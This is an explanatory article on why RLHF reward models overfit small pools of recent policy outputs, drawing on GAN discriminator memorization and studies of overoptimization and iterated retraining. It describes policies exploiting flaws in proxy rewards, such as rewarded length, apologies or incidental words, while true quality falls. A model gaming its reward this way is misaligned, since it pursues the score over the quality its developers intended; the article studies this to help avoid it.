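# Reward model overfitting to small pools of recent policy samples

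## What is a reward model, and why retrain it on the policy's newest outputs?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for a better response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because reinforcement learning needs a score for every response written by the policy, the model being trained. A single run can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, while a team of annotators can compare some tens of thousands.

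As training changes the policy, its responses drift away from the ones the annotators compared, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. Developers can retrain the reward model on outputs from the policy's latest version (the fresh pool). A large fresh pool should restore the accuracy, but with a small one, the reward model may fit the particular outputs in the pool and fail to learn what makes an output good. Researchers who train image generators met a similar problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose scoring network can memorize a small collection of photographs.

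### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model already fine-tuned to imitate example responses. The model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

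The second step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt $s$ and responses $a_1$ and $a_0$ with scores $R(s,a_1)$ and $R(s,a_0)$,

$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 raises that to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

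Developers fit the network by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the collected pairs, where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 5 gives a loss below 0.01. The loss never reaches zero, so training always favors widening the gap, using any feature that helps. Many accidental features consistently separate winners from losers in a pool of 50 pairs, but few do in a pool of 100,000.

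In the third step the policy maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for straying from its starting point:

$$R(s,a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

The penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. An average log ratio of 5 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) means that responses are typically about 150 times as probable under the new policy as under the old. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

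### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

The annotators judged responses from the starting policy, but the reward model has to score responses from every later one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines the resulting difference in prediction quality as the reward-model generalization gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more comparisons of the starting policy's responses do not necessarily close this gap. A network can rarely represent human preferences exactly, so training makes it more accurate on responses like those in its data while allowing larger errors elsewhere. The parameters that best predict preferences on the old policy's responses are therefore generally not the best for the new policy's, even with unlimited comparisons.

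They illustrate this with a toy task. The policy is a cloud of points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface over it, and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points accurately near the starting cloud, but its accuracy fell quickly as the cloud moved. The true reward rose for a while and then fell.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues gave more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy would be more likely to write, then refitted the reward model without any new labels. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty forward while keeping the original reward model reached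 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the gain in that run, so only part of the improvement is evidence about stale reward models.

A stale reward model tends to make errors tied to features that were harmless in the original data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A more familiar example is length. If longer answers were better among the annotated responses, a reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will then move toward answers far longer than any the annotators saw.

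### Overoptimization

Training against an imperfect score eventually does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Its score, called the gold reward, was the experiment's standard of quality. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. When they optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Continuing to train past the point where the gold reward stalls or drops is called overoptimization.

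Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the original policy has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses costs about 6 nats. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

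$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty weight above. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Under best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The best-of-$n$ form, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, later predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization.

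In the same experiments, reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making four passes over the same data instead of one left the gold reward unchanged, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. These reward models were trained starting from a general language model, and a reward model that already works may need far fewer new comparisons to adjust.

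*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula above fitted those methods too. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. In their idealized model, ten times as many comparisons justify optimizing the policy only about 2.3 nats further in KL divergence. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest set covered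 two prompts and the largest 1,000. The law may therefore reflect the number of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They also drew every sample from one fixed policy and did no retraining.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much retraining should help, but did not test the result. If developers split a run covering distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback at each stage, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up. Keeping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constant is demanding, because each new reward model must be as good on its own stage as the first was on the first stage. A reward model fitted to 100,000 comparisons and then refitted to a few hundred recent ones might not meet that condition.

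### Overfitting, as distinct from overoptimization

A network overfits when it does better on its training examples than on held-out examples from the same source, and the usual measure is the gap between the two. If a reward model ranks 98% of its training pairs correctly but only 65% of held-out pairs, much of what it learned is specific to the training pairs. In the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where training and held-out results differ on the same task, from overoptimization, where the policy does get better at the task it was given but that task was the wrong one.

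If the reward model overfits in RLHF, its quirks become part of the target that the policy is trained to pursue. Lambert reprints a plot from a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that comes close to isolating this effect. They split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so a general flaw in human judgment would have shown up in both, which means the later gains were specific to the first model.

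When testing a retrained reward model, it matters where the held-out examples come from. Staleness is poor accuracy on the latest policy's outputs when the reward model has never trained on any of them. In sample memorization, the reward model has trained on a fresh pool of those outputs and does well on it, but does badly on held-out fresh samples, which are outputs of the same policy that its developers kept out of training.

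### The generative adversarial network

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a way of training a generator with a scoring network that never stops changing. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at a sample and outputs the probability that it is real, that is, that it came from the training data. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

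$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator takes one or more steps on a batch of real samples and a batch of newly generated ones, then the generator takes a step toward producing samples that the discriminator scores as more likely to be real.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, where the two terms are the probabilities of the sample under the data and under the generator. A sample three times as likely under the data as under the generator gets 0.75. When the generator matches the data exactly, every sample gets 0.5. The score depends only on how likely a sample is under the data relative to the generator, so it measures quality only to the extent that the features distinguishing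 real samples from generated ones also make them better.

The formula also assumes unlimited data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, which was one reason they alternated short steps.

### Where the new labels come from

An output from the latest policy is of no use for retraining until something marks it as better or worse than another.

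The most direct source of new labels is another round of comparisons by humans or, in an experiment, by a gold reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included a version of RLHF that keeps collecting samples during training and periodically retrains the reward model on them. The policy can generate any number of responses, but labels are scarce because people have to read those responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) adds that repeated collection makes the whole system harder to optimize and that keeping label quality high over a long period takes significant work.

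Lang and colleagues have the system label its own outputs. The policy writes ten responses to an instruction, and an algorithm groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group holds a big enough share of the ten, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. *West-of-N* (2024) describes a simpler scheme in which an existing preference model picks the winner of each pair. Labels then cost almost nothing, but the data is still limited by the prompts and the variety among outputs. If all ten responses mean the same thing, the instruction yields no pair. The labels also bring in no outside judgment of quality. Reported results are mixed. Human judges preferred the responses of Lang and colleagues' system to a reference model's 57.4% of the time, against 55.1% for ordinary RLHF. When Ackermann and colleagues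 reimplemented the method for summarization, it did worse than ordinary RLHF on average, though their run was shorter and results varied widely between seeds.

A third option is to train a discriminator to tell reference outputs, written by an expert or a stronger model, from the policy's own outputs. The references count as good and the policy's outputs as bad, so no one has to judge them. The discriminator can then replace the reward model in language-model training. The number of prompts with reference outputs is limited, and so is the number of recent policy outputs if the discriminator trains only on the latest batch. Developers can also keep older batches, but those came from earlier versions of the policy, so learning to separate them from the references may do little to help the discriminator evaluate the current policy.

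### The central question

Whatever the source of the labels, a reward model retrained on a small fresh pool will learn some way to separate the outputs labelled better from those labelled worse. The distinction it learns may track quality or only incidental features of the latest samples. Testing the model on new samples from the same policy shows whether the distinction still holds, but one that holds may still be unrelated to quality, so that needs a separate check.

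Suppose the current policy usually opens its answers with "Certainly" and the reference outputs never do. A discriminator that relies on this word will classify held-out fresh samples almost perfectly. Its training and held-out accuracy will agree because it has not memorized particular outputs. But a policy trained against this discriminator can improve its score by dropping "Certainly" without changing the quality of its answers. Detecting this problem requires a comparison with human judges or a gold reward, because held-out fresh samples will not reveal it.

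## What goes wrong when a GAN discriminator is trained on too few images?

Once a GAN's discriminator has memorized its few real images, its scores can stop guiding the generator toward better images. Researchers have measured this failure closely in image generators but much less in language-model reward models, so this section uses the image results as a reference case.

### The experiment on subsets of a face collection

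Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, studied this problem by training a GAN called StyleGAN2 on different amounts of data from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of human faces. They used random subsets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 faces, the full 70,000, and 140,000, which they reached by adding a mirror image of every photograph. They trained the GAN from scratch three times at each size, each time with a new random subset and new starting weights.

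They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image classifier called Inception converts every image into a list of numbers describing its content. One then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

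A lower FID is better, and two collections of images with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero. A generator that produces good faces with too little variety gets a high FID, because the covariance of its images differs from that of the real ones. Karras and colleagues always compared 50,000 generated images with all the available real ones, whatever subset the GAN had trained on.

Training began the same way at every dataset size. FID fell at first and then began to rise, and the rise came sooner with fewer images. Without any remedy, quality and variety were generally poor below 30,000 images. In the full runs, the discriminator received 25 million real images, counting repeats, so each face in a subset of 5,000 appeared about 5,000 times, compared with about 180 times for each image in the set of 140,000.

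Two later works give baseline figures for StyleGAN2 on these faces. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) collected results from earlier papers, and Jiang, Dai and colleagues reran the baseline in *Deceive D* (2021).

| Training faces | FID, collected by the 2022 survey | FID, rerun by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.2 | 86.4 |
| 5,000 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
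| 7,000 | – | 27.7 |
| 70,000 | – | 3.9 |

The two columns differ by 12 to 14 points at the same size, so the individual values are rough. The trend is much larger than this difference.

Even a generator that returned its training images unchanged would get a nonzero FID on a small training set, because a small sample never matches the full collection exactly. Karras and colleagues simulated such a generator and found the effect negligible with 20,000 images or more but dominant with 2,000 or fewer. At 1,000 faces, the copying generator did about as well as their own remedy, for which the survey lists an FID of 21. StyleGAN2 without the remedy scored around 100, far worse than copies of the training set would have, so its generator had not simply learned to reproduce any images the discriminator had memorized.

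How many images count as too few depends on what they show. Karras and colleagues also trained the unmodified StyleGAN2 on three sets of animal faces, each with roughly 5,000 images at the same resolution. FID was 3.5 for wild animals, 5.1 for cats and 19.4 for dogs. A second metric, designed to avoid the small-sample bias, gave the same order. The paper does not isolate the cause, though a natural guess is that some sets are more varied than others. A sample count that is safe for one task may therefore not be safe for another.

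### How the discriminator's scores change

Karras and colleagues tracked the discriminator's raw scores for three groups: the real images it trained on, newly generated images, and real images held out of training. A positive score means "real" and a negative one "generated".

At first, the discriminator's scores for training images and generated images overlapped. The two sets of scores then drifted apart symmetrically around zero, and FID began to worsen at about the point where they stopped overlapping. Jiang and colleagues saw the same drift in their own runs, and it was much faster with 7,000 faces than with 70,000. Late in training on the smaller set, the discriminator could classify every image correctly and with high confidence.

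Scores on the held-out photographs show that the discriminator was memorizing its training images and increasingly separating them from everything else. The held-out photographs are real faces from the same collection, so a discriminator that had learned what real faces look like should score them like the training images. Instead, their scores moved toward those of the generated images. The drift alone does not establish memorization, because a discriminator that had found a real flaw in every generated face would separate the training images from the generated ones just as cleanly.

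A small calculation shows why this is where unlimited training on a finite set leads. In the formula for the ideal discriminator, $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$, a finite set of $N$ training images replaces the true $p_{\text{data}}$ with a version that puts probability $1/N$ on each training image and zero on every other. A generator that spreads its output over a continuous range of images gives zero probability to any exact image. The formula then becomes

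$$D(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a training image} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is any other image the generator can produce.} \end{cases}$$

A discriminator that has fully memorized its $N$ training images gives a score of 0 to an unseen photograph within the generator's range. It also gives 0 to both bad and nearly perfect generated images, so the generator gets no gradient toward better ones. Real networks vary smoothly and never reach this limit, but they get closer to it when $N$ is smaller and each image is repeated more often.

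### Features that no longer affect the score

Karras and colleagues also looked at what the generator receives from the discriminator. Let $x = G(z)$ be a generated image and $\theta$ the generator's weights. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D(G(z))}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor has an entry for every pixel, showing how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and can be drawn as a map over the image. In a run on 10,000 faces, the maps were detailed early in training but very simple later. By then, in the paper's words, the discriminator was using "only a handful of features", which left the generator free to produce nonsensical images.

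This evidence is weaker than the score curves because it consists of example maps, with no count of the features in use, but it bears most directly on the damage. A discriminator could have drifting scores and misjudge held-out photographs while still pushing the generator in useful directions. The first factor in the chain rule is the signal that pushes the generator. If the score no longer depends on whether a face's two eyes are level, no training step will correct a face with eyes that aren't level. The generator may drift in any respect that the discriminator ignores without affecting the score.

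When Jiang and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on small image sets, the human and cat faces it generated had ripples across them, the cartoon faces had misplaced features, and the birds against busy backgrounds were distorted throughout. Nobody traced these defects to particular ignored features.

A language model trained by reinforcement learning gets no such map, because text has no pixels to adjust by small amounts. But if two responses differ only in something the reward model ignores, such as whether a cited date is right, they get the same score, so training doesn't push the model toward either one. The KL penalty in RLHF limits the resulting drift, even in features the reward model ignores, while the face generator had no such limit.

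### Near-perfect on training images, near chance on the rest

Two years earlier, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, had found that a discriminator memorized its training images even in a GAN that worked very well. They trained their GAN, BigGAN, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training and jumped sharply when training collapsed. Suspecting memorization, they tested discriminators from before the collapse on ImageNet's training and validation images. Accuracy was above 98% on the training images and between 50% and 55% on the validation images, whichever regularization method they used.

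They describe the second figure as no better than random guessing. This is slightly overstated if the figure covers only validation photographs, which are all real. A discriminator that calls half of the unseen photographs real, but almost none of the generated images, can still partly tell the two apart. Its error rate on generated images would also be needed to determine how well. Either way, the gap of more than 40 points is clear evidence of memorization.

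Brock and colleagues were not much troubled by the discriminator's overfitting. In their view, its role is to distill the training data and give the generator a useful signal, which doesn't explicitly require it to generalize. Their results gave this view some support. BigGAN lowered the best FID on ImageNet at its resolution from 18.65 to 7.4. They also searched for the training photographs nearest to their generated images and found them visibly different, so the generator was not copying.

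They considered whether memorization might contribute to the collapses. Under this explanation, once the discriminator confidently classifies every training photograph correctly, the loss gives it almost no further gradient from real images, while generated images keep pushing its outputs downward. Eventually it misclassifies many real photographs at once and receives a large correction, which would explain the sudden spikes they saw in its weights. They tested fixes based on this explanation, but widening the margin within which examples still contribute to the loss (by up to three times) did not prevent collapse, and using a smaller discriminator or randomly dropping its units made training worse. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradients kept training stable but cut a standard measure of image quality by 45%. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on a collection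 of 292 million photographs, which suggests that more data helps, although that collection also differed in content.

This result may differ from the face experiment because a discriminator has to use many features to memorize a million varied photographs, and the generator can learn from those features. A few features may be enough to memorize 5,000 faces. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a large gap between training and held-out accuracy is a warning, but the harm depends on what else the scoring network has learned.

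In another BigGAN experiment, Brock and colleagues froze the discriminator shortly before a collapse and continued training the generator. The generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. The result shows how quickly a generator can exploit a scoring network that no longer changes, such as a frozen discriminator or its counterpart, a stale reward model.

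### How the diagnosis stands now

Other experiments support the link to small datasets. *Differentiable Augmentation* (2020) reports that BigGAN, trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images), began to worsen early in training and then collapsed. Changes to the discriminator's training, including the adaptive augmentation that Karras and colleagues proposed, recover much of the lost quality, which suggests that the generator is not the only cause.

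Karras and colleagues found that neither shrinking the discriminator nor pretraining it prevented overfitting on small image sets. Shrinking it so that it could store less generally hurt quality. Starting from a GAN trained on another set of faces helped greatly, and the unmodified system quickly reached a reasonable FID on small sets, but the gains soon reversed as training continued. Freezing part of the pretrained discriminator did not stop this. Reward models almost always start from a pretrained language model, and pretraining may likewise let them learn from far fewer samples but still memorize those samples if training goes on too long.

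In their survey and benchmark *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) treat small datasets as an unsolved problem with several causes. They list general GAN problems that persist on small datasets: difficulty converging, mode collapse (the generator produces one output whatever its input) and vanishing gradients from a discriminator that succeeds too well. They add that small datasets also bring overfitting and a lack of diversity. They define an overfitted network as one that can only reproduce its training samples, which describes a generator that copies. When the unmodified StyleGAN2 was trained on 1,000 faces, however, the discriminator memorized the images and the generator did much worse than copying them. Discriminator overfitting thus remains a well-supported explanation of the failure on the face subsets, but it does not explain everything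 that goes wrong with little data.

### Which pool is small

In these GANs, the small pool is the fixed set of real images, which the discriminator can memorize. It can't memorize the generated images, because their supply is unlimited and it is rarely trained on the same one twice. It therefore classifies images it has never seen as generated, even when they are real.

When a reward model is retrained, policy samples are usually the scarce data. Suppose developers have 50,000 reference answers and 500 outputs from the latest policy, which are labeled bad. A discriminator can fit this data by memorizing the 500 outputs and giving everything else a high score. It then scores a held-out output from the same policy as if it were a reference, which is the reverse of the error in the face experiment. The effect on training is similar, because the policy's next outputs all get nearly the same score.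 If annotators instead compare pairs of fresh outputs, the preferred and rejected outputs are equally scarce. If reference answers are also scarce, the discriminator may memorize them too, as it did the faces.

Each round also replaces the fresh pool, so a reward model has far less time to memorize any one output. It may go over 500 fresh outputs two or three times before the next round, whereas a discriminator on the smallest face subset trained on the same photographs thousands of times over a whole run. What the reward model memorized also loses some of its influence as the policy changes, while a discriminator that has memorized a fixed set of faces applies the same mistaken boundary for the rest of training.

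Each round supplies little evidence about which features matter. A feature that is unrelated to quality and present in one response of each pair at random will appear in the winning response in at least 32 of 50 pairs about 3% of the time, and in the losing response equally often. Among 1,000 independent features of this kind, around 65 will appear to predict the label with at least 64% accuracy. With 5,000 pairs, practically none will. A reward model can learn such a feature in a single pass, without memorizing any individual response, so replacing the pool quickly does not prevent this. The same features will probably not predict the label in the next pool, but other accidental features will, and in the meantime the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

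## What happens when a reward model is retrained only on the newest labelled outputs?

In the most direct experiment on language models, retraining the reward model each round on only 1,000 new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs prevented a collapse in the gold reward, but keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds as well worked better. The experiment did not measure memorization, but a reward model of that size can probably fit 1,000 comparisons whatever their labels.

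### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole RLHF cycle four times. In each round, the latest policy, a model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 chatbot requests. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response. The researchers trained a small reward model (70 million parameters in the main runs, 160 million in others) on these labels, then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so the policy could move more than 200 nats from its starting point.

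Each round, the reward model started from the same pretrained checkpoint with a new output layer and trained for five passes over its data. Its only information about earlier rounds therefore came from the comparisons in its training set. In the runs that tested different training sets, the policy also restarted from the same fine-tuned model each round, as in Bai et al. (2022).

Wolf and colleagues tried three training sets. The first held only the latest round's comparisons. The second held all the comparisons so far, similar to how a replay buffer keeps older outputs in use when a reward model trains continuously. The third was sampled equally from all rounds and had the same total size as a single round. The table compares the three sets at the fourth round, including the number of updates, calculated from their batch size of 32.

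| Training set | Comparisons | Policies that wrote the responses | Updates | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | starting policy | 156 | falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4, latest round only | 1,000 | round 3 policy | 156 | stays positive |
| Round 4, constant-size sample | 1,000 | starting policy and round 1–3 policies | 156 | stays positive, slightly higher |
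| Round 4, all rounds | 4,000 | starting policy and round 1–3 policies | 625 | highest, most clearly at 50–200 nats |

The methods ranked in the same order in the second round, and most gained little after the third. The runs on the latest round alone did slightly worse than those on the constant-size sample, but this difference is uncertain because they used only four random seeds, while most results come from eight.

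### Amount of data and age of data

These results partly separate the effect of having more comparisons from the effect of having newer ones.

The first round and the latest-only fourth round used the same number of comparisons, starting reward model and starting policy, but the responses came from different policies. Training on comparisons of the starting policy's outputs led to a collapse at high KL divergence, while training on comparisons of a heavily optimized policy's outputs did not. A fresh pool of 1,000 comparisons was therefore useful, even though Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed close to chance. One possible reason is that an overoptimized policy writes some very bad responses, which are easy to tell from the others.

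The latest-only set and the constant-size sample were the same size, but only about a quarter of the sample was fresh. Replacing three quarters of the fresh comparisons with older ones did no visible harm and may have helped a little. Using all rounds kept the same mix of ages but quadrupled the amount of data, which brought a clear improvement. In this experiment, having four times as much data mattered more than having only the newest data.

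The larger set also gave the reward model four times as many updates, because the number of passes stayed at five. A fairer test would have equalized the updates, but Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over the same data made no difference to the gold reward, so the updates are probably not the main explanation. New instructions are not the explanation either, because the algorithm that Wolf and colleagues give uses the same instructions in every round. The extra comparisons were therefore of new responses to old instructions. When they drew the constant-size sample so that each instruction appeared exactly once, the results changed little.

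Restarting the policy each round makes old comparisons more useful. Early in the fourth round, the policy writes much as it did at the start of the first, and the first round's comparisons cover those responses well. If a reward model is trained on the latest round alone, its training data includes only what the policy wrote at the end of the third round. If the policy instead continued from where it had stopped, the first round's comparisons would cover outputs it no longer produced.

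In some runs, Wolf and colleagues kept training the same policy from round to round, and these runs had the worst results. Policies that overoptimized in the first two rounds never recovered, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. But these runs used the constant-size sample, so they do not show how training the reward model on only the latest round would work with a continuing policy, where fresh data should have the greatest advantage.

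Another way to retain old information is to keep the old reward models and discard their data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their weights, and using the lowest score that any of them gave. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close, by the fourth round, to the results of training on all the data.

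### Why the results do not reveal memorization

Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues had the policy respond to 2,000 held-out instructions and compared the reward model's average score with the gold reward. The gap shrank from round to round. But a reward model can overrate these responses because it has memorized its training pairs, because the policy has changed since it generated those pairs, or because a small network cannot represent the gold reward model's judgments. The paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on its training pairs or on held-out fresh samples, and both are needed to isolate memorization.

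Wolf and colleagues also report a second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. They rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores so that each set had mean zero and variance one, then measured how much the two distributions differed. In the final round, the reward models trained only on the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the measure doesn't compare the two models' scores for the same response. A reward model that produced exactly the gold scores but assigned them to the wrong responses would have a discrepancy of about zero.

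*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives some indication of the likely accuracy, since Wolf and colleagues largely followed its training setup. Coste and colleagues trained reward models for five passes on 46,000 instructions and reached 60–75% accuracy on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%. In some runs they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, which makes high accuracy harder to reach. Reward models trained on a forty-sixth of that data are unlikely to have done better on new pairs, but they could have been much more accurate on the pairs they trained on.

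### How many comparisons can a reward model fit regardless of the labels?

A simplified reward model gives a concrete answer. Suppose developers freeze the pretrained network and train only its output layer. The network turns each response into a list of $d$ numbers $\phi$, and the score is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$. The reward model ranks a pair correctly when

$$w \cdot (\phi_{\text{winner}} - \phi_{\text{loser}}) > 0.$$

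Each comparison is then a single point in $d$ dimensions, the difference between the two lists. Swapping the winner and the loser reflects that point through the origin. Fitting all the labels means finding a plane through the origin (a hyperplane when $d$ is above three) with every point on the correct side.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the $2^N$ possible labelings of $N$ points such a hyperplane can produce:

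$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

If someone chose each label by flipping a fair coin, the chance of a perfect fit would be $C(N,d)/2^N$. This equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses, so it is easy to calculate.

The value of $d$ depends on the width of the network. Wolf and colleagues built their reward models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The paper *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists a width of 512 for the 70-million-parameter model and 768 for the 160-million-parameter one. For the smaller model and 1,000 comparisons, the chance of a perfect fit equals the chance of getting at most 511 heads in 999 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is 499.5, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the chance is about 78%. For 4,000 comparisons, it equals the chance of at most 511 heads in 3,999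 tosses, which practically never happens.

| Comparisons with random labels | Chance of a perfect fit, 512 features | Chance of a perfect fit, 768 features |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 900 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1,100 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,536 | practically 0 | 50% |
| 4,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The chance is exactly one half when there are twice as many comparisons as features, and it changes quickly on either side of that point. In the experiment, one round of data is just below this threshold for the smaller model, and all four rounds together are far above it for both models.

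Cover's formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them lie in a common hyperplane through the origin. Responses from one policy resemble each other, so their differences may lie close to a lower-dimensional space, which would leave the reward model with fewer usable features than its width. But real labels are easier to fit than random labels when the features carry some information about quality. Wolf and colleagues also trained the whole network, which can change the features themselves. The 70-million-parameter model has about 19 million parameters outside its word embeddings, so it can fit more than an output layer alone.

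This doesn't prove that their reward models memorized a round. The models received only 156 small updates on it, although held-out loss can worsen after a single pass. The calculation does show that one can conclude little from high training accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, since a model could reach 100% even with meaningless labels. If the output layer of a frozen network correctly ranked all 4,000 pairs, that would be much better evidence that the labels depend on the network's features.

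A perfect fit also inflates the scores. If some $w$ ranks every training pair correctly, doubling it always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so further training keeps increasing the gaps between scores. This also exaggerates the scores on new responses, including the wrong ones. With enough comparisons, some pairs conflict with the rest. Widening the gaps raises the loss on those pairs, so a finite $w$ minimizes the total loss.

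The 160-million-parameter reward models consistently gave higher gold rewards than the smaller ones, even though they can memorize more. This is only weak evidence against memorization as the main limit on these reward models, because better pretrained features could have outweighed any extra memorization.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues call their reweighting of old comparisons off-policy corrected reward modeling. The weight of each comparison is the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the policy that wrote them:

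$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(a_0 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(a_0 \mid s)}.$$

With unlimited data, the weighted average loss on the old comparisons equals the average loss on comparisons of the current policy's own responses. With limited data a few comparisons can receive nearly all the weight. Statisticians describe the result with the effective sample size,

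$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

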